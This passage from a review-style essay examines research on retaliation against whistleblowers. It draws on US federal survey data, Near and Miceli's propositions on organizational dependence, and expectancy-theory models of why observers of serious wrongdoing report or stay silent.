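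External reports are probably too rare among federal employees to have an effect this large. In the Merit Systems Protection Board's 2010 survey, at most 6 percent of observers had gone to an outside watchdog, the police, Congress, the news media or an advocacy group. That is about one in eight of those who told someone able to act. This share would result if, for example, minor and serious reports were equally common, and 5 percent of the minor ones and 20 percent of the serious ones went outside. With the same retaliation rates as before, the gap would then be 6 points instead of 12.

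Retaliation can also lead people to report externally, whereas the example assumes that external reporting provokes the retaliation. Rehg and colleagues found that women who had experienced more retaliation were more likely to blow the whistle again through external channels, but they found no such relationship for men.

This reverse path alone could produce a strong association between external reporting and retaliation. Imagine that 100 people report internally and managers punish 20 of them. Ten of those 20 then go to a regulator, as do 5 of the 80 who were not punished. A survey would find that 10 of the 15 external reporters had suffered retaliation, or 67 percent, compared with 10 of the 85 who reported only internally, or 12 percent. External reporting would look dangerous even though it had caused no retaliation. Researchers cannot tell the two paths apart from a survey that records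 whether reports and reprisals happened but not when.

### Powerful wrongdoers and senior whistleblowers

Sumanth, Mayer and Kay (2011) observe in *Why good guys finish last* that whistleblowers often suffer retaliation from people who stand to benefit from the wrongdoing. A director can write a damaging appraisal or cancel a promotion, whereas a junior clerk can do little more than snub the whistleblower. If directors also tend to commit the more serious wrongdoing, retaliation will rise with seriousness because the wrongdoers have more power to retaliate.

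The federal figures are consistent with this but do not prove it. In 2010, reporters whose identity was known mentioned an unhappy supervisor or higher-level manager more often than unhappy co-workers. These managers may have been the wrongdoers themselves, or they may have disliked the embarrassment, but the survey results do not show which.

For a potential whistleblower, exposing a director's small expenses fraud could be riskier than exposing a technician's dangerous mistake if retaliation depends mostly on the wrongdoer's power, but less risky if it depends mostly on the harm. Researchers could test which matters more by measuring harm and power separately, then comparing cases of similar harm in which the wrongdoers had different ranks.

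Serious reports may also attract more retaliation partly because experienced employees are the ones who make them. Parmerlee, Near and Jensen (1982), in *Correlates of Whistle-Blowers' Perceptions of Organizational Retaliation*, surveyed people who had filed complaints of employment discrimination. Organizations were more likely to retaliate against those whom they valued for their age, experience or education. Edirisinghe and colleagues suggest that older whistleblowers may know more about the organization's activities and so could expose more serious misconduct.

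The military data make this less convincing as a general explanation, because among the men at the base, those with less power suffered more retaliation. A discrimination complaint against an employer also differs from a report about stolen supplies, so the relationship between status and retaliation may depend on the kind of case. The whistleblower's seniority could therefore make the effect of seriousness look larger than it is, or hide it.

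### One person's account

Of the 34 studies in the review by Edirisinghe and colleagues, 31 relied solely on the whistleblower's perspective. Two took the wrongdoer's perspective, and one took that of other people, such as colleagues. In most of this research, the same person reports how serious the wrongdoing was and how badly managers behaved afterwards. Someone who thinks badly of the employer may exaggerate both, which would create a correlation between seriousness and retaliation even if neither affected the other.

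Whistleblowers can also misread their treatment. A manager may have planned a poor appraisal before the employee made the report, or may transfer her for a legitimate reason but explain it badly. The Merit Systems Protection Board lists both poor communication of this kind and real reprisals as possible reasons why employees perceive retaliation. Managers' accounts are not conclusive either, because those who do retaliate have a reason to present it as ordinary management.

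Retaliation may also change how people remember the wrongdoing. The engineer at the ventilator manufacturer might have thought that a missing pressure test was a careless lapse. If managers then moved her to a worse job, she could reasonably infer that they had something larger to hide. A year later she might describe the case as serious, and a survey would record a serious report followed by retaliation. If they had thanked her and tested the ventilators, she might remember the missing test as a minor problem that the firm fixed.

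A general habit of exaggeration cannot easily explain the pattern at the military base, because such a habit should have linked seriousness with retaliation among men as well. Retaliation could still have changed women's view of the wrongdoing more than men's, especially if the wrongdoing had hurt the women personally. A study could avoid much of this problem by recording how serious people thought a case was on the day they reported it and then following their careers.

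Very few studies come close to that design. Edirisinghe and colleagues class 30 of the 34 as cross-sectional, meaning the researchers collected their data at one point in time. The four they call longitudinal include the 1989 federal comparison, which questioned different people each time, and a study of what happened to companies after whistleblowers exposed financial misconduct.

Faulty memory and exaggeration would make the link between seriousness and retaliation look stronger than it is, while workforce surveys that miss dismissed employees would make it look weaker. The size of each bias is unknown, so the published correlations could be too high or too low. The direction of the effect is less uncertain. There are several plausible reasons why people who report serious wrongdoing would face more retaliation, including external reports and powerful wrongdoers, and none of the studies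 found that they faced less.

### Did stronger legal protection reduce retaliation?

The relationship between retaliation and seriousness would matter less if the law could prevent most retaliation. The federal surveys offer a rough test of whether it can, because Congress strengthened the protection of civil servants while the Merit Systems Protection Board was collecting data. The Civil Service Reform Act had prohibited reprisals in 1978, two years before the first survey. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 lowered the burden of proof for employees who alleged reprisal and gave them wider rights to a hearing. The act also made the Office of Special Counsel, where they could complain, independent of the Board.

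Neither period shows an improvement for identified reporters. Between 1980 and 1983, the surveys that Miceli and Near compared in their 1989 study, the Merit Systems Protection Board saw no measurable progress in shielding them from reprisal. After the 1989 Act the recorded rate was higher:

| Survey | Identified reporters who experienced reprisal or threats | Reporters identified as the source | Implied share of all reporters |
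|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 (14 agencies) | 20% | 76% | 15% |
| 1983 (executive branch) | 24% | 61% | 15% |
| 1992 | 37% | 53% | 20% |
| 2010 | 36% | 43% | 15% |

The last column again assumes no retaliation against anonymous reporters. Its figures are probably too low for 1992 and 2010, when people who had told only family, friends or co-workers counted as reporters. Even so, the growth in anonymous reporting may have protected more people from retaliation than the change in the law did.

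The rise from 24 to 37 percent does not show that the 1989 Act backfired. If the 1983 figure came from the list of effects on the whistleblower, the comparable figure for 1992 is between 19 and 31 percent, and much of the increase could disappear. Employees may also have become more likely to recognize and report reprisals as they learned about their rights. In 1992, 79 percent told the Merit Systems Protection Board that their agency had not informed them what rights they would have if they suffered retaliation. By 2010, 55 percent agreed that their agency had educated them about their rights. Over the same period, the share of victims who took no action in response to retaliation fell from 45 to 26 percent.

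These comparisons also lack a control group of similar employees without the new protection, and federal managers, budgets and workplaces changed between the surveys. A 1993 review, *Explaining the Whistle-Blowing Process*, partly addressed this by also comparing American states with and without whistleblowing laws. It concluded that legal sanctions had been "singularly unsuccessful" in encouraging people to report, and that organizations' own formal procedures had done somewhat better. That conclusion is only about willingness to report, and a law that fails to encourage reports might still compensate some victims of retaliation.

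Norway may be a more hopeful case. Its Working Environment Act protects whistleblowers against dismissal more strongly than American or British law does, and in their review, Edirisinghe and colleagues cite a study in which three out of four Norwegian municipal workers who saw serious misconduct reported it. But Norwegian workplaces also have less distance between managers and staff, which Edirisinghe and colleagues think may itself reduce bad experiences after a report. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of the law from the effect of the culture.

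American law covers personnel actions, such as demotions, transfers and formal appraisals, but leaves out much of what whistleblowers experience. Among federal employees who described reprisals or threats in 2010, 64 percent said co-workers or managers had shunned them, the most common complaint, and 54 percent reported verbal harassment or intimidation. An employee can rarely get a hearing over being shunned by a colleague. The overall rates also combine minor and serious cases, so they might not show it if the law protected people in minor disputes but failed them in serious ones.

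## Does an organization retaliate more when it depends on the wrongdoing?

Organizations probably do retaliate more when they depend on the wrongdoing, but researchers have rarely tested this directly. The best evidence comes from a survey of internal auditors, who suffered retaliation more often when stopping the wrongdoing would have hurt the company's performance. Other studies measure dependence only roughly or look at a different outcome, such as whether the report worked. This evidence is enough to warn a potential whistleblower, but not to estimate how much the risk rises. Researchers have paid more attention to whether organizations avoid retaliating against whistleblowers they need, and their results conflict.

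### Power and dependence

Both claims start from a theory that the sociologist Richard Emerson published in 1962. Emerson argued that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B depends on A more when A controls something B badly needs, and less when B can get it elsewhere. The owner of a village's only well has power over everyone who drinks from it, and loses most of that power when somebody digs a second well.

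In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), the management scholars Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik applied this reasoning to the resources that organizations need, such as money, materials and customers. Whoever supplies a resource that an organization can't do without can influence what it does. Near and Miceli then applied the idea to the relationship between whistleblowers and their employers.

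The engineer depends on the ventilator manufacturer for her salary, and it depends on her for her skills. She is less dependent if another firm would hire her or her family could support her, and the manufacturer is less dependent if it can easily find another engineer. Near and Miceli's Proposition 8a is that reprisal is more likely when the organization does not depend heavily on the whistleblower. An employee who is hard to replace can leave and take her knowledge with her. She may also be more credible, and managers may fear that the public would back her.

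Near and Miceli expected large organizations to retaliate more because they can hand one person's duties to somebody else. But size is a poor test of whether dependence affects retaliation. A small firm may need its only product as badly as it needs the engineer who reports wrongdoing involving it, which would give the firm reason both to spare her and to silence her.

Proposition 9, which is about the activity instead of the person, predicts that organizations will more often refuse to stop wrongdoing, and more often punish whoever reports it, "when they are highly dependent upon their wrongful behavior". Emerson's theory alone does not imply this, because a practice cannot hold power over anyone. Near and Miceli make the connection through threat, citing a 1979 book by Deena Weinstein on opposition within bureaucracies. The more an organization needs a practice, the more a report threatens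 it, and the more reason managers have to punish or silence the whistleblower.

But punishing the whistleblower as an example to others is only one of the options Near and Miceli list for managers who feel threatened. Managers can also try to buy her compliance, isolate her from colleagues, or attack her credibility. A manufacturer that needs to keep shipping untested ventilators might promote the engineer to keep her quiet. Dependence therefore gives managers a strong reason to resist change, but a weaker reason to do it by punishing the whistleblower.

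### Need and alternatives

Dependence on the wrongdoing has two parts: how critical the activity is to the organization's survival, and whether the organization has another way to get the same result. In Near and Miceli's example, a multinational company bribes local officials so that its sales offices in a foreign country can operate. The bribes are critical because the company would lose the market without them. But if it can win the officials over legally, such as by offering jobs to their children (which Near and Miceli treated as legal in 1985), it can stop the bribes and keep its offices. The company depends heavily on bribery only if it has no such substitute.

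Near and Miceli also describe an opposing effect. A company that learns from an internal whistleblower that its product may injure people might halt production for fear of lawsuits if the whistleblower goes public. Production was critical to the company before the report, but the risk of exposure has made it more expensive than the alternatives.

For example, suppose a dangerous product earns a company $10 million a year, a safer version would earn $4 million, and public exposure of the danger would cost it $100 million. Switching to the safer version would avoid that risk but reduce earnings by $6 million a year.

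| Situation | Chance of exposure | Expected cost of exposure | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has complained | 2% | $2 million | Keep the dangerous product |
| An employee reports it internally | 10% | $10 million | Switch to the safer version |
| Managers silence her | 3% | $3 million | Keep the dangerous product |
| Managers punish her and she goes to the press | 30% | $30 million | Switch to the safer version |

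The internal report makes the safer version the better choice, but it also makes silencing the employee attractive if managers believe they can do it. Whether fear of exposure protects or endangers a whistleblower may therefore depend on how managers expect her to react to punishment. Managers could also stop the activity and still punish her for forcing them to, since the four-decision model treats these as separate choices.

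### Dependence and seriousness

Serious wrongdoing and wrongdoing that an organization depends on are easy to confuse, because famous scandals often involve both. But either can occur without the other:

| | The organization needs the activity | The organization could easily stop it |
|---|---|---|
| **Serious wrongdoing** | A mining company dumps toxic waste in a river because it can't afford to treat it | A surgeon operates while drunk at a hospital with plenty of other surgeons |
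| **Minor wrongdoing** | A delivery firm's drivers park illegally every day because there are no legal spaces near its customers | An office manager takes printer paper home |

Suppose an employee reports each case. If dependence drives retaliation, the delivery firm should retaliate more readily than the hospital, but if seriousness drives it, the hospital should retaliate more. Comparing the mining company with the printer paper case doesn't help us tell which explanation is right, because both predict more retaliation by the mining company.

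In real cases, seriousness and dependence may tend to occur together, which would make their effects hard to separate. Once managers know about serious wrongdoing that doesn't benefit the organization, they have good reason to stop it. The serious wrongdoing that continues long enough for someone to report it may therefore be mostly the kind the organization needs. If so, part of the link between seriousness and retaliation in the federal and military surveys could be an effect of dependence.

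A manager can depend on wrongdoing even when the organization does not. Suppose a sales director invents orders to earn a bonus. The company loses money on the bonus and would be better off without the fraud, so under Proposition 9 it has no reason to retaliate. But the director has a strong reason to get rid of anyone who noticed. An employee can judge her own risk by asking who would lose if the wrongdoing stopped and whether those people control her job.

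### Do organizations spare the people they need?

Proposition 8a predicts that more valued employees will face less retaliation, but Parmerlee and colleagues found in 1982 that they faced more. They also found that retaliation was more common against people whose cases lacked public support, which does fit a theory of power.

Near co-wrote the 1982 study, but three years later she and Miceli called its measures of dependence "crude" and its results mixed. The study measured employees' value by age, experience and education, which make someone useful to employers in general but don't show how much a particular organization depends on that person. The sample included supermarket cashiers and nurses, and a cashier with 25 years' experience may be easier to replace than a newly qualified nurse on an understaffed ward.

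Age is also a problematic measure because it may reflect both the employee's dependence on the organization and the organization's dependence on the employee. Near and Miceli expected older employees to be more dependent on their employers because they would lose their years of investment in the organization if they left. A 58-year-old supervisor may be valuable to her company and also unable to find a similar job. If managers know that she can't easily leave, they can punish her and keep her skills. The theory would then predict retaliation against her, because the prediction depends on how much she needs the company compared with how much it needs her.

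*What Difference Can One Person Make?* (2005), a survey study of whether whistleblowing works, found that the organization's dependence on the whistleblower in the particular situation predicted how effective the report was, but the whistleblower's demographic characteristics did not. If the same holds for retaliation, age and education would be poor measures of dependence for testing Proposition 8a.

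*Antecedents and Outcomes of Retaliation Against Whistleblowers* partly supports the proposition, since low power was associated with more retaliation among men but not among women. This may help explain the 1982 result, because Near and Miceli describe that study's participants as complainants in sex discrimination cases, most of whom were presumably women. A woman who complains of sex discrimination also accuses her employer of undervaluing her, so an organization that needed her might still resent her claim.

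Valued employees may also know about more serious wrongdoing. A finance director who reports fraud is harder to replace than a clerk, but she can also do the company more damage. Proposition 8a is about how hard an employee is to replace, and studies that measure only rank or education can't separate that from the damage she can do. Her value to the organization may therefore not protect her, especially if she reports something its leaders badly want to hide.

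### Retaliation over activities that companies need

The most direct test of Proposition 9 comes from a study, co-written by Miceli, that surveyed 490 internal auditors who had reported misconduct at their companies. According to *Whistle-blowers face retaliation*, a news summary of the study, about 8 percent of the auditors said they had experienced retaliation. Retaliation was more likely if stopping the wrongdoing would have harmed the company's performance, or if the wrongdoing had harmed the general public.

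The first result is close to what Proposition 9 predicts, but it covers only part of dependence. It measures how much the company would lose by stopping, not whether the company had an alternative. A firm may lose some profit by ending a practice and still have several acceptable ways to replace it.

Dependence may not be the whole explanation, because the second result concerns seriousness. According to the news summary, both results mean that the more damage the whistleblower did to the company, the more likely retaliation became. On this view, managers punish people for the damage their reports do, whether the company loses a profitable practice or the public gets angry. The hospital with the drunk surgeon could then retaliate even though it doesn't need him, because patients might sue or go elsewhere when they found out.

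The same cases may also account for both results, because practices that harm the public can be profitable. A factory, for example, can save money by polluting a river. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to compare cases in which the public suffered similar harm but the company had different amounts to lose by stopping.

Only about 39 people (8 percent of 490) suffered retaliation, which limits the precision of any such comparison. If stopping the activity would have hurt the company in half the cases, the retaliation rates in the two halves would have to differ by about 5 percentage points (5.5 versus 10.5 percent, for example) to rule out chance with reasonable confidence. A much smaller effect would be hard to detect, and even an effect of this size could easily be 50 percent smaller or larger in another sample.

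The kind of wrongdoing also matters. Most of the auditors' cases involved waste of company resources, embezzlement, or employees taking bribes and kickbacks. These usually hurt the company, so it rarely depends on them and may welcome the report. This could partly explain why auditors faced retaliation so much less often than federal employees did. But the gap may also exist because auditors report problems as part of their job, and because the federal rate includes threats and leaves out anonymous reporters. The auditors' low rate is a poor guide to the risk for an employee who reports a practice that earns her company most of its income.

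The survey also linked retaliation to anonymity and to unresolved complaints. Auditors who reported anonymously but were later identified may have faced more retaliation than those who complained openly. Miceli suggested that managers see them as cowardly or disloyal. Dependence could also explain the link, because an auditor who knows that the company needs the activity may expect reprisal and hide her name. The link with unresolved complaints fits Proposition 9, which predicts that an organization dependent on the wrongdoing will both continue it and punish the whistleblower. But an auditor whose complaint is unresolved may also keep pressing it, and managers may punish her for persisting.

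Like most of this research, the survey relied only on the whistleblowers' own accounts, so punishment may have affected how much the auditors thought the company needed the activity. Auditors are better placed than most employees to judge what a practice is worth to a company, but the survey would be more convincing if financial records confirmed their judgement.

### Misconduct built into the business

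For *Whistle-Blower Disclosures and Management Retaliation* (1999), Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe surveyed and interviewed American whistleblowers and people who saw wrongdoing but stayed silent. They too found that retaliation was most certain and most severe when the misconduct was systemic, significant, and part of how the organization regularly made a profit. They also found that neither personal characteristics nor any particular method of disclosure protected whistleblowers. Edirisinghe and colleagues list the study among those that covered disregard of safety protocols, so it covers more than financial wrongdoing.

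A company that makes its money through misconduct probably depends on it. But "systemic and significant" also describes wrongdoing that is serious, happens often and involves senior managers, each of which could lead to retaliation. For example, if a nursing home chain bills for treatment it never provides, the false bills may keep it solvent, but they also cost patients and insurers a great deal, and executives probably approved them. If the chain retaliated severely against a nurse who exposed the billing, any of these factors could explain it. The study is therefore better evidence that whistleblowers are in danger when these factors occur together than that dependence causes the retaliation.

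Rothschild and Miethe did not draw their whistleblowers at random from a workforce, which could distort the comparison between small and systemic cases. If people tended to enter the sample either because managers had punished them or because their case was large, the sample would miss many people who reported something small and were not punished. Reporting small wrongdoing would then look more dangerous than it is, and the study would understate the difference in retaliation between small and systemic cases.

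### What the other studies measured

Several studies by Near and Miceli give Proposition 9 only indirect support. Miceli and Near (1985) found that whistleblowers were more likely to go outside the organization when it appeared to depend on the wrongdoing and threatened retaliation. Because the outcome was the choice of channel, the result does not show that dependent organizations punished more people. It does suggest that dependence could increase retaliation indirectly. If dependence makes an internal report look hopeless, more people will go to outsiders, and managers may punish them for that.

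The 1985 study also covered only 15 organizations. Miceli and Near combined individual questionnaires with archival records and measures of each organization's climate. If they measured dependence for each organization as a whole, they had only 15 values to compare, however many employees replied. Such a measure would also treat all wrongdoing in an organization alike, although the organization might depend on one questionable practice and not on another.

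Their 1986 study examined retaliation, but the findings that Edirisinghe and colleagues attribute to it concern the seriousness of the wrongdoing and the hostility of supervisors and top managers. The review by Edirisinghe and colleagues links retaliation to the type of wrongdoing, its seriousness and the wrongdoer's power. It doesn't list dependence on the wrongdoing, even though resource dependence is one of the three theories that researchers in the field use most. Researchers have mainly used that theory to ask whether an organization needs the whistleblower.

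Miceli and Near's 2002 work and *What Difference Can One Person Make?* both deal with effectiveness, meaning whether a report gets the wrongdoing stopped. The latter found that dependence on the wrongdoing also predicted effectiveness. If reports failed more often where dependence was high, as the theory implies, this would support Proposition 9's claim that organizations will refuse to stop, but it would not test the proposition's claim about punishment.

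Neither the frequency of wrongdoing nor its cost is a good measure of how much an organization depends on it. The federal surveys recorded frequency, and an organization may come to rely on something it does every week. But some frequent wrongdoing, such as employees stealing stationery, is of no use to the agency. Similarly, an organization may depend more on a $500 bribe that keeps a factory open than on $1 million of waste that benefits nobody.

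### The reports that nobody makes

Surveys of retaliation cover only people who reported, and Near and Miceli point out that observers may keep quiet when they think the organization depends on the wrongdoing and won't change. Even with a good measure of dependence, these surveys could therefore miss many of the cases in which dependence would have led to punishment.

Suppose 100 people observe wrongdoing at companies that depend on it, and another 100 at companies that don't. If everyone reported, managers would punish 40 people in the first group and 20 in the second. But suppose half of those 40 expect to be punished and stay silent. Managers at the dependent companies then punish 20 of the 80 people who report, or 25 percent. At the other companies, everyone reports and managers punish 20 percent. A survey of people who reported would find a gap of 5 percentage points, although the true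 difference in risk is 20 points.

The bias could also run the other way. In a 1983 laboratory study by Joanne Martin and colleagues, which Near and Miceli describe, participants played employees whom their employer had treated unfairly. Those who learned that their position was critical to the organization were more willing to fight back, however large the unfairness, but only by less legitimate means such as working slowly. The experiment did not test whistleblowing, and the participants in critical positions also had other advantages. But if people who feel indispensable are also more willing to report wrongdoing, some will overestimate their protection, and surveys will contain more of these misjudgements than a random group of employees would make.

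Researchers could reduce these problems by asking observers, before they decide whether to report, what the organization would lose by stopping the wrongdoing and whether it has an alternative. Accountants or engineers who don't know what happened to the observers could check those answers against company records. Following the observers who stayed silent as well as those who reported would show how often dependence prevents a report, which counts of retaliation don't measure.

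## How do people decide when both the harm and the likely punishment are great?

When the harm and the likely punishment are both great, the decision seems to depend heavily on whether the observer thinks a report would work. Serious harm gives people more reason to report, but this matters little if they expect managers to ignore them. Some people report anyway out of a sense of duty. Most of the evidence comes from studies that ask people what they would do, and the results conflict on whether more people stay silent because they fear punishment or because they think reporting is futile.

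### Weighing the harm against the risk

Near and Miceli based their account of the decision on expectancy theory, which the psychologist Victor Vroom set out in 1964. According to this theory, people consider which outcomes an action is likely to bring and how much they want or fear each one. For whistleblowers, the outcomes that matter most are an end to the wrongdoing and retaliation. In simplified form, an observer reports if

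p × V > r × C

Here p is the chance that reporting works, V is the value the observer places on stopping the harm, r is the chance of retaliation, and C is how bad retaliation would be for her. V and C are in the same arbitrary unit, and all four numbers are her estimates, which may be wrong.

The engineer at the ventilator manufacturer may estimate p by multiplying the probabilities of several steps. She might see an 80 percent chance that senior managers would read her complaint and a 75 percent chance that they would resume testing if they read it, which gives a p of 0.6. She can also learn from earlier complaints. If managers ignored the last two people who complained and moved one of them to a worse job, she will lower p and raise r.

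Three invented cases show how the comparison works:

| Case | p × V | r × C | Decision | Highest C she would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor wrongdoing | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.2 × 20 = 4 | Report | 30 |
| Serious wrongdoing that the organization could easily stop | 0.6 × 40 = 24 | 0.3 × 20 = 6 | Report | 80 |
| Serious wrongdoing that the organization depends on | 0.1 × 40 = 4 | 0.8 × 60 = 48 | Stay silent | 5 |

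The harm is equally great in the last two cases, and the difference between them comes from dependence. If Near and Miceli's Proposition 9 is right, dependence lowers p and raises r. The example also assumes that dependent organizations punish more harshly, which raises C.

The observer would report only if managers became more responsive and retaliation also decreased. If the law only reduced the likelihood and severity of retaliation to the level of the second case, she would compare 4 with 6 and stay silent. If managers became as responsive as in the second case but punished her as harshly as before, she would compare 24 with 48 and stay silent.

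The last column shows why people facing the same facts may decide differently. An observer with another job waiting might put C at 4 and report even in the third case.

Reporting can therefore rise with seriousness overall and still be rare when the organization depends on the wrongdoing. Suppose that, because personal risks vary, 50 percent of observers report minor wrongdoing, 80 percent report serious wrongdoing that the organization could easily stop, and 5 percent report serious wrongdoing that it depends on. If the organization depends on the wrongdoing in one serious case in five, observers report 65 percent of serious cases. A survey that compared only minor and serious wrongdoing would show more reporting of serious wrongdoing, but not that 95 percent of observers stay silent in the cases that are hardest to stop.

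The four numbers also affect one another. Near and Miceli expected seriousness to raise p as well as V, because others are more likely to think a serious problem deserves attention. They cite interviews by the sociologist Marshall Clinard, in which executives were more supportive of whistleblowing about serious wrongs. Seriousness may raise p when the problem is a drunk surgeon whom the hospital can replace, but not when it is a practice that keeps the company solvent.

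Doubt about the facts lowers the expected benefit of reporting without reducing the risk of punishment. If the engineer thinks there is an even chance that the untested ventilators are faulty, the expected benefit of reporting them is half what it would be if she were certain. Managers may punish her just as severely if she turns out to be wrong.

Taken literally, the formula implies that a large enough harm outweighs any retaliation. If V were 4,000 in the third case, p × V would be 400, far more than 48. But V measures how much the observer cares, which may not grow in proportion to the number of people in danger. Raising V may also have no effect if efficacy is a threshold, as Near and Miceli suggest, and people stop considering a report once it looks futile.

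### What duty changes

Some people report wrongdoing because they think they ought to, whatever comes of it. The formula can include this as an extra term:

p × V + D > r × C

D is the value the observer places on having done the right thing, and it does not depend on p. An observer can therefore report out of duty even when the report has no chance of success, which the original formula rules out.

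Duty has the greatest effect when the decision is close. Suppose a report has a 0.1 chance of stopping a harm that the observer values at 40, and a 0.3 chance of bringing retaliation, a harm she values at 20. She compares 4 with 6 and stays silent, but a D of 3 would lead her to report. In the third case above, D would have to exceed 44, so doing her duty would have to matter more to her than stopping the harm, which she values at 40. A few people may feel that strongly. Others may treat duty as a rule that they do not weigh against anything, and the formula does not describe them.

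A laboratory experiment by Schmolke and Utikal (2016) gives some support for a separate duty term. Participants could report misconduct to an authority with the power to punish it. Simply commanding them to report made them more likely to do so, although a command doesn't change the chance of success or what the reporter stands to lose. This could reflect obedience rather than conscience. Rewards also increased reporting, and fines for staying silent increased it most. A fine acts on the same side of the formula as duty, because it makes silence more expensive. Participants hurt by the misconduct reported it more often than those who were unaffected or profited from it.

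Latan, Chiappetta Jabbour and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes You a Whistleblower?*, link duty to public service motivation, a readiness to act for the public interest that researchers often find in government employees. They argue that this motivation can lead people to sacrifice themselves for others, through their values or anger at what they have seen. This could make government employees more willing than company employees to report a danger to the public.

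The Merit Systems Protection Board's 2010 federal survey is consistent with that. Respondents said that saving lives would matter more to their decision about whether to report wrongdoing than whether they faced punishment or a reward. This answer could reflect either the value of the lives or a duty to protect them, and respondents risked nothing by giving it.

Duty might also work through anticipated regret. If an observer expects to blame herself for a death she could have prevented, she has something to fear from silence as well as from reporting, and that fear should grow with the harm. Khan, Saeed and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Whistleblowing Intention*, tested this on 354 employees of telecommunications companies in Islamabad, Pakistan. They asked about seriousness and the threat of retaliation first, about regret a month later, and about willingness to report a month after that.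 Separating the questions makes it harder for respondents to fit their later answers to their earlier ones.

Khan and colleagues concluded that seriousness increased willingness to report, partly through regret, and that threat reduced it. Their figures do not support all of this. The effect through regret was negative (−0.07), so regret would have made people in serious cases less willing to report. One analysis linked greater threat to less willingness, but another linked it to more.

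Their measure of seriousness is also doubtful. They asked respondents whether they had seen any of 14 activities in the past year, so the measure may reflect how many kinds of wrongdoing people had noticed rather than how serious it was. Its correlation with willingness to report was 0.76, while the correlation between frequency and actual reporting in the US federal data was about 0.10. The study is a reason to investigate regret further, but not good evidence that regret makes people speak up.

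### Why threats and rewards work in different cases

In *When Would You Do It?*, Masser and Brown (1996) gave questionnaires to 48 white-collar workers to test how the seriousness of malpractice and the threat of retaliation together affect willingness to report. The workers were more willing to report serious malpractice and less willing when the threat was high, but the threat made a significant difference only when the malpractice was serious. Workers who thought a report would bring change were also more willing to make one.

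This seems to conflict with Near and Miceli's prediction that people will report wrongdoing if they think it is important enough to endure retaliation for. It also seems surprising given an experiment by Paul Andon, Clinton Free and colleagues, described by UNSW BusinessThink, in which about 80 accountants said whether they would report a fraud. A reward made more difference to those who thought the fraud less serious, whereas threats mattered in serious cases.

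The formula can explain both results. Suppose that p × V is 3 in a minor case and 10 in a serious one:

| Situation | Minor case (p × V = 3) | Serious case (p × V = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary risk (r × C = 4) | Stay silent | Report |
| Ordinary risk, plus a reward worth 2 | Report | Report |
| High threat (r × C = 12), no reward | Stay silent | Stay silent |

A threat of retaliation can prevent a report only if the person would otherwise have made one. Few people plan to report minor malpractice, but many more plan to report serious malpractice, so threats can deter more reports when the malpractice is serious. Threats may therefore do the most harm in the cases where reports would be most valuable.

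Forty-eight participants are too few to settle the matter. Threats may deter people in minor cases too, but by an amount too small for Masser and Brown to detect. Both studies measured what people intended to do, which probably exaggerates the effect of seriousness.

Paying whistleblowers may help least when retaliation is likely. In the experiment *Whistleblowing on Fraud for Pay*, when the threat of retaliation was low, money increased participants' trust in the organization, which made them more willing to report. When the threat was high, money had no significant effect on trust. *Motivating Whistleblowers*, a laboratory experiment by Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, found little sign that participants who reported for moral reasons resented being offered money. Rewards increased reporting without substantially weakening the motives that came from expecting other people's approval or disapproval.

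Rewards that depend on success are also weaker incentives when success is unlikely. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, but only if their information leads to successful action. If W is the reward, the observer's expected gain is p × (V + W). In the third invented case, where p is 0.1, W would have to exceed 440 to outweigh an expected cost of 48. If p were 0.6, W would only have to exceed 40. A large reward is therefore much more useful if the regulator is likely to act, even if managers are unlikely to.

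### Fear or futility?

The largest surveys suggest that whether reporting will be effective matters more to people than fear of retaliation. According to Near and Miceli, about 80 percent of respondents to the 1980 federal survey chose effectiveness as one of their two most important motives, while about 40 percent chose protection from retaliation.

Those who had actually kept quiet gave similar answers. In 1980, 70 percent of the federal employees who had seen wrongdoing did not report it. Of these, 53 percent told the Merit Systems Protection Board that they kept quiet partly because they thought nothing would be done, and 19 percent partly because they feared reprisal. GAO notes that in the 1983 survey, 69 percent of observers stayed silent, and 53 percent again said that nothing would be done.

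The figure for fear could be too low, since people may be more willing to blame managers for ignoring complaints than to admit they were afraid. In 1980, only 45 percent of employees were confident that their supervisor would not act against them for reporting through official channels.

Mayer, Nurmohamed and colleagues (2013) give more weight to fear in *Encouraging employees to report unethical conduct internally*. They studied why people report misconduct more often when their supervisors and co-workers behave ethically, using a survey of 33,756 employees at 16 manufacturing and technology firms. Of these employees, 6,554 had seen misconduct in the past year, and about half of those had reported it.

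An ethical supervisor made more difference to reporting when co-workers were ethical too, and lower fear of retaliation explained part of this combined effect. Each extra point of fear on a five-point scale was associated with about 25 percent lower odds of having reported. Mayer and colleagues measured fear of mild retaliation, asking people whether managers would see them as troublemakers and co-workers would see them as snitches, but not whether they expected to lose their jobs.

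Cause and effect could also run the other way. The survey recorded current fears and past reports, so someone who had reported misconduct without suffering for it may have become less afraid.

The survey had no questions about futility. Mayer and colleagues compared the two explanations only in a laboratory experiment with 116 people, with an average age of about 20. Each participant joined an online team competing for $300, not knowing that the experimenter controlled the other five members. The team leader stressed either following the rules or winning. One teammate then announced that he had looked up the answers on his phone, which the rules forbade, and the others either objected or congratulated him.

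Afterwards the experimenter asked participants whether any issues had come up, and 47 percent mentioned the cheating. A leader who stressed the rules made participants more likely to mention it, but only if their teammates had also objected. As in the survey, lower fear explained part of this effect. The belief that reporting would be futile explained none of the effect and was almost unrelated to whether people reported.

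But participants in this experiment had little reason to care whether reporting would achieve anything. The task was over, the rule-breaking harmed nobody outside the competition, and they only had to answer a question the experimenter had already asked. The engineer would have to start a difficult dispute to get the tests resumed, and has much more reason to care whether she would succeed.

The two sets of findings also differ in that federal employees said what would matter to their decision, while Mayer and colleagues studied what changes when supervisors and co-workers are ethical. Ethical colleagues may be able to protect a whistleblower without being able to persuade the directors to act. Suppose that p is 0.1 throughout a company, because its directors never act on complaints, but r is 0.2 in friendly departments and 0.6 in hostile ones. Fear of retaliation would then explain all the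 differences between departments, even though most people in every department stayed silent because they thought reporting was futile.

Studies of people who have already reported wrongdoing also seem to support the idea that efficacy matters. Near and Miceli cite two from 1983, one by Near and Jensen and one that they wrote with Jensen. In these studies, complainants' willingness to complain again was closely related to whether they thought managers' attitudes had changed, but not to whether they had suffered retaliation.

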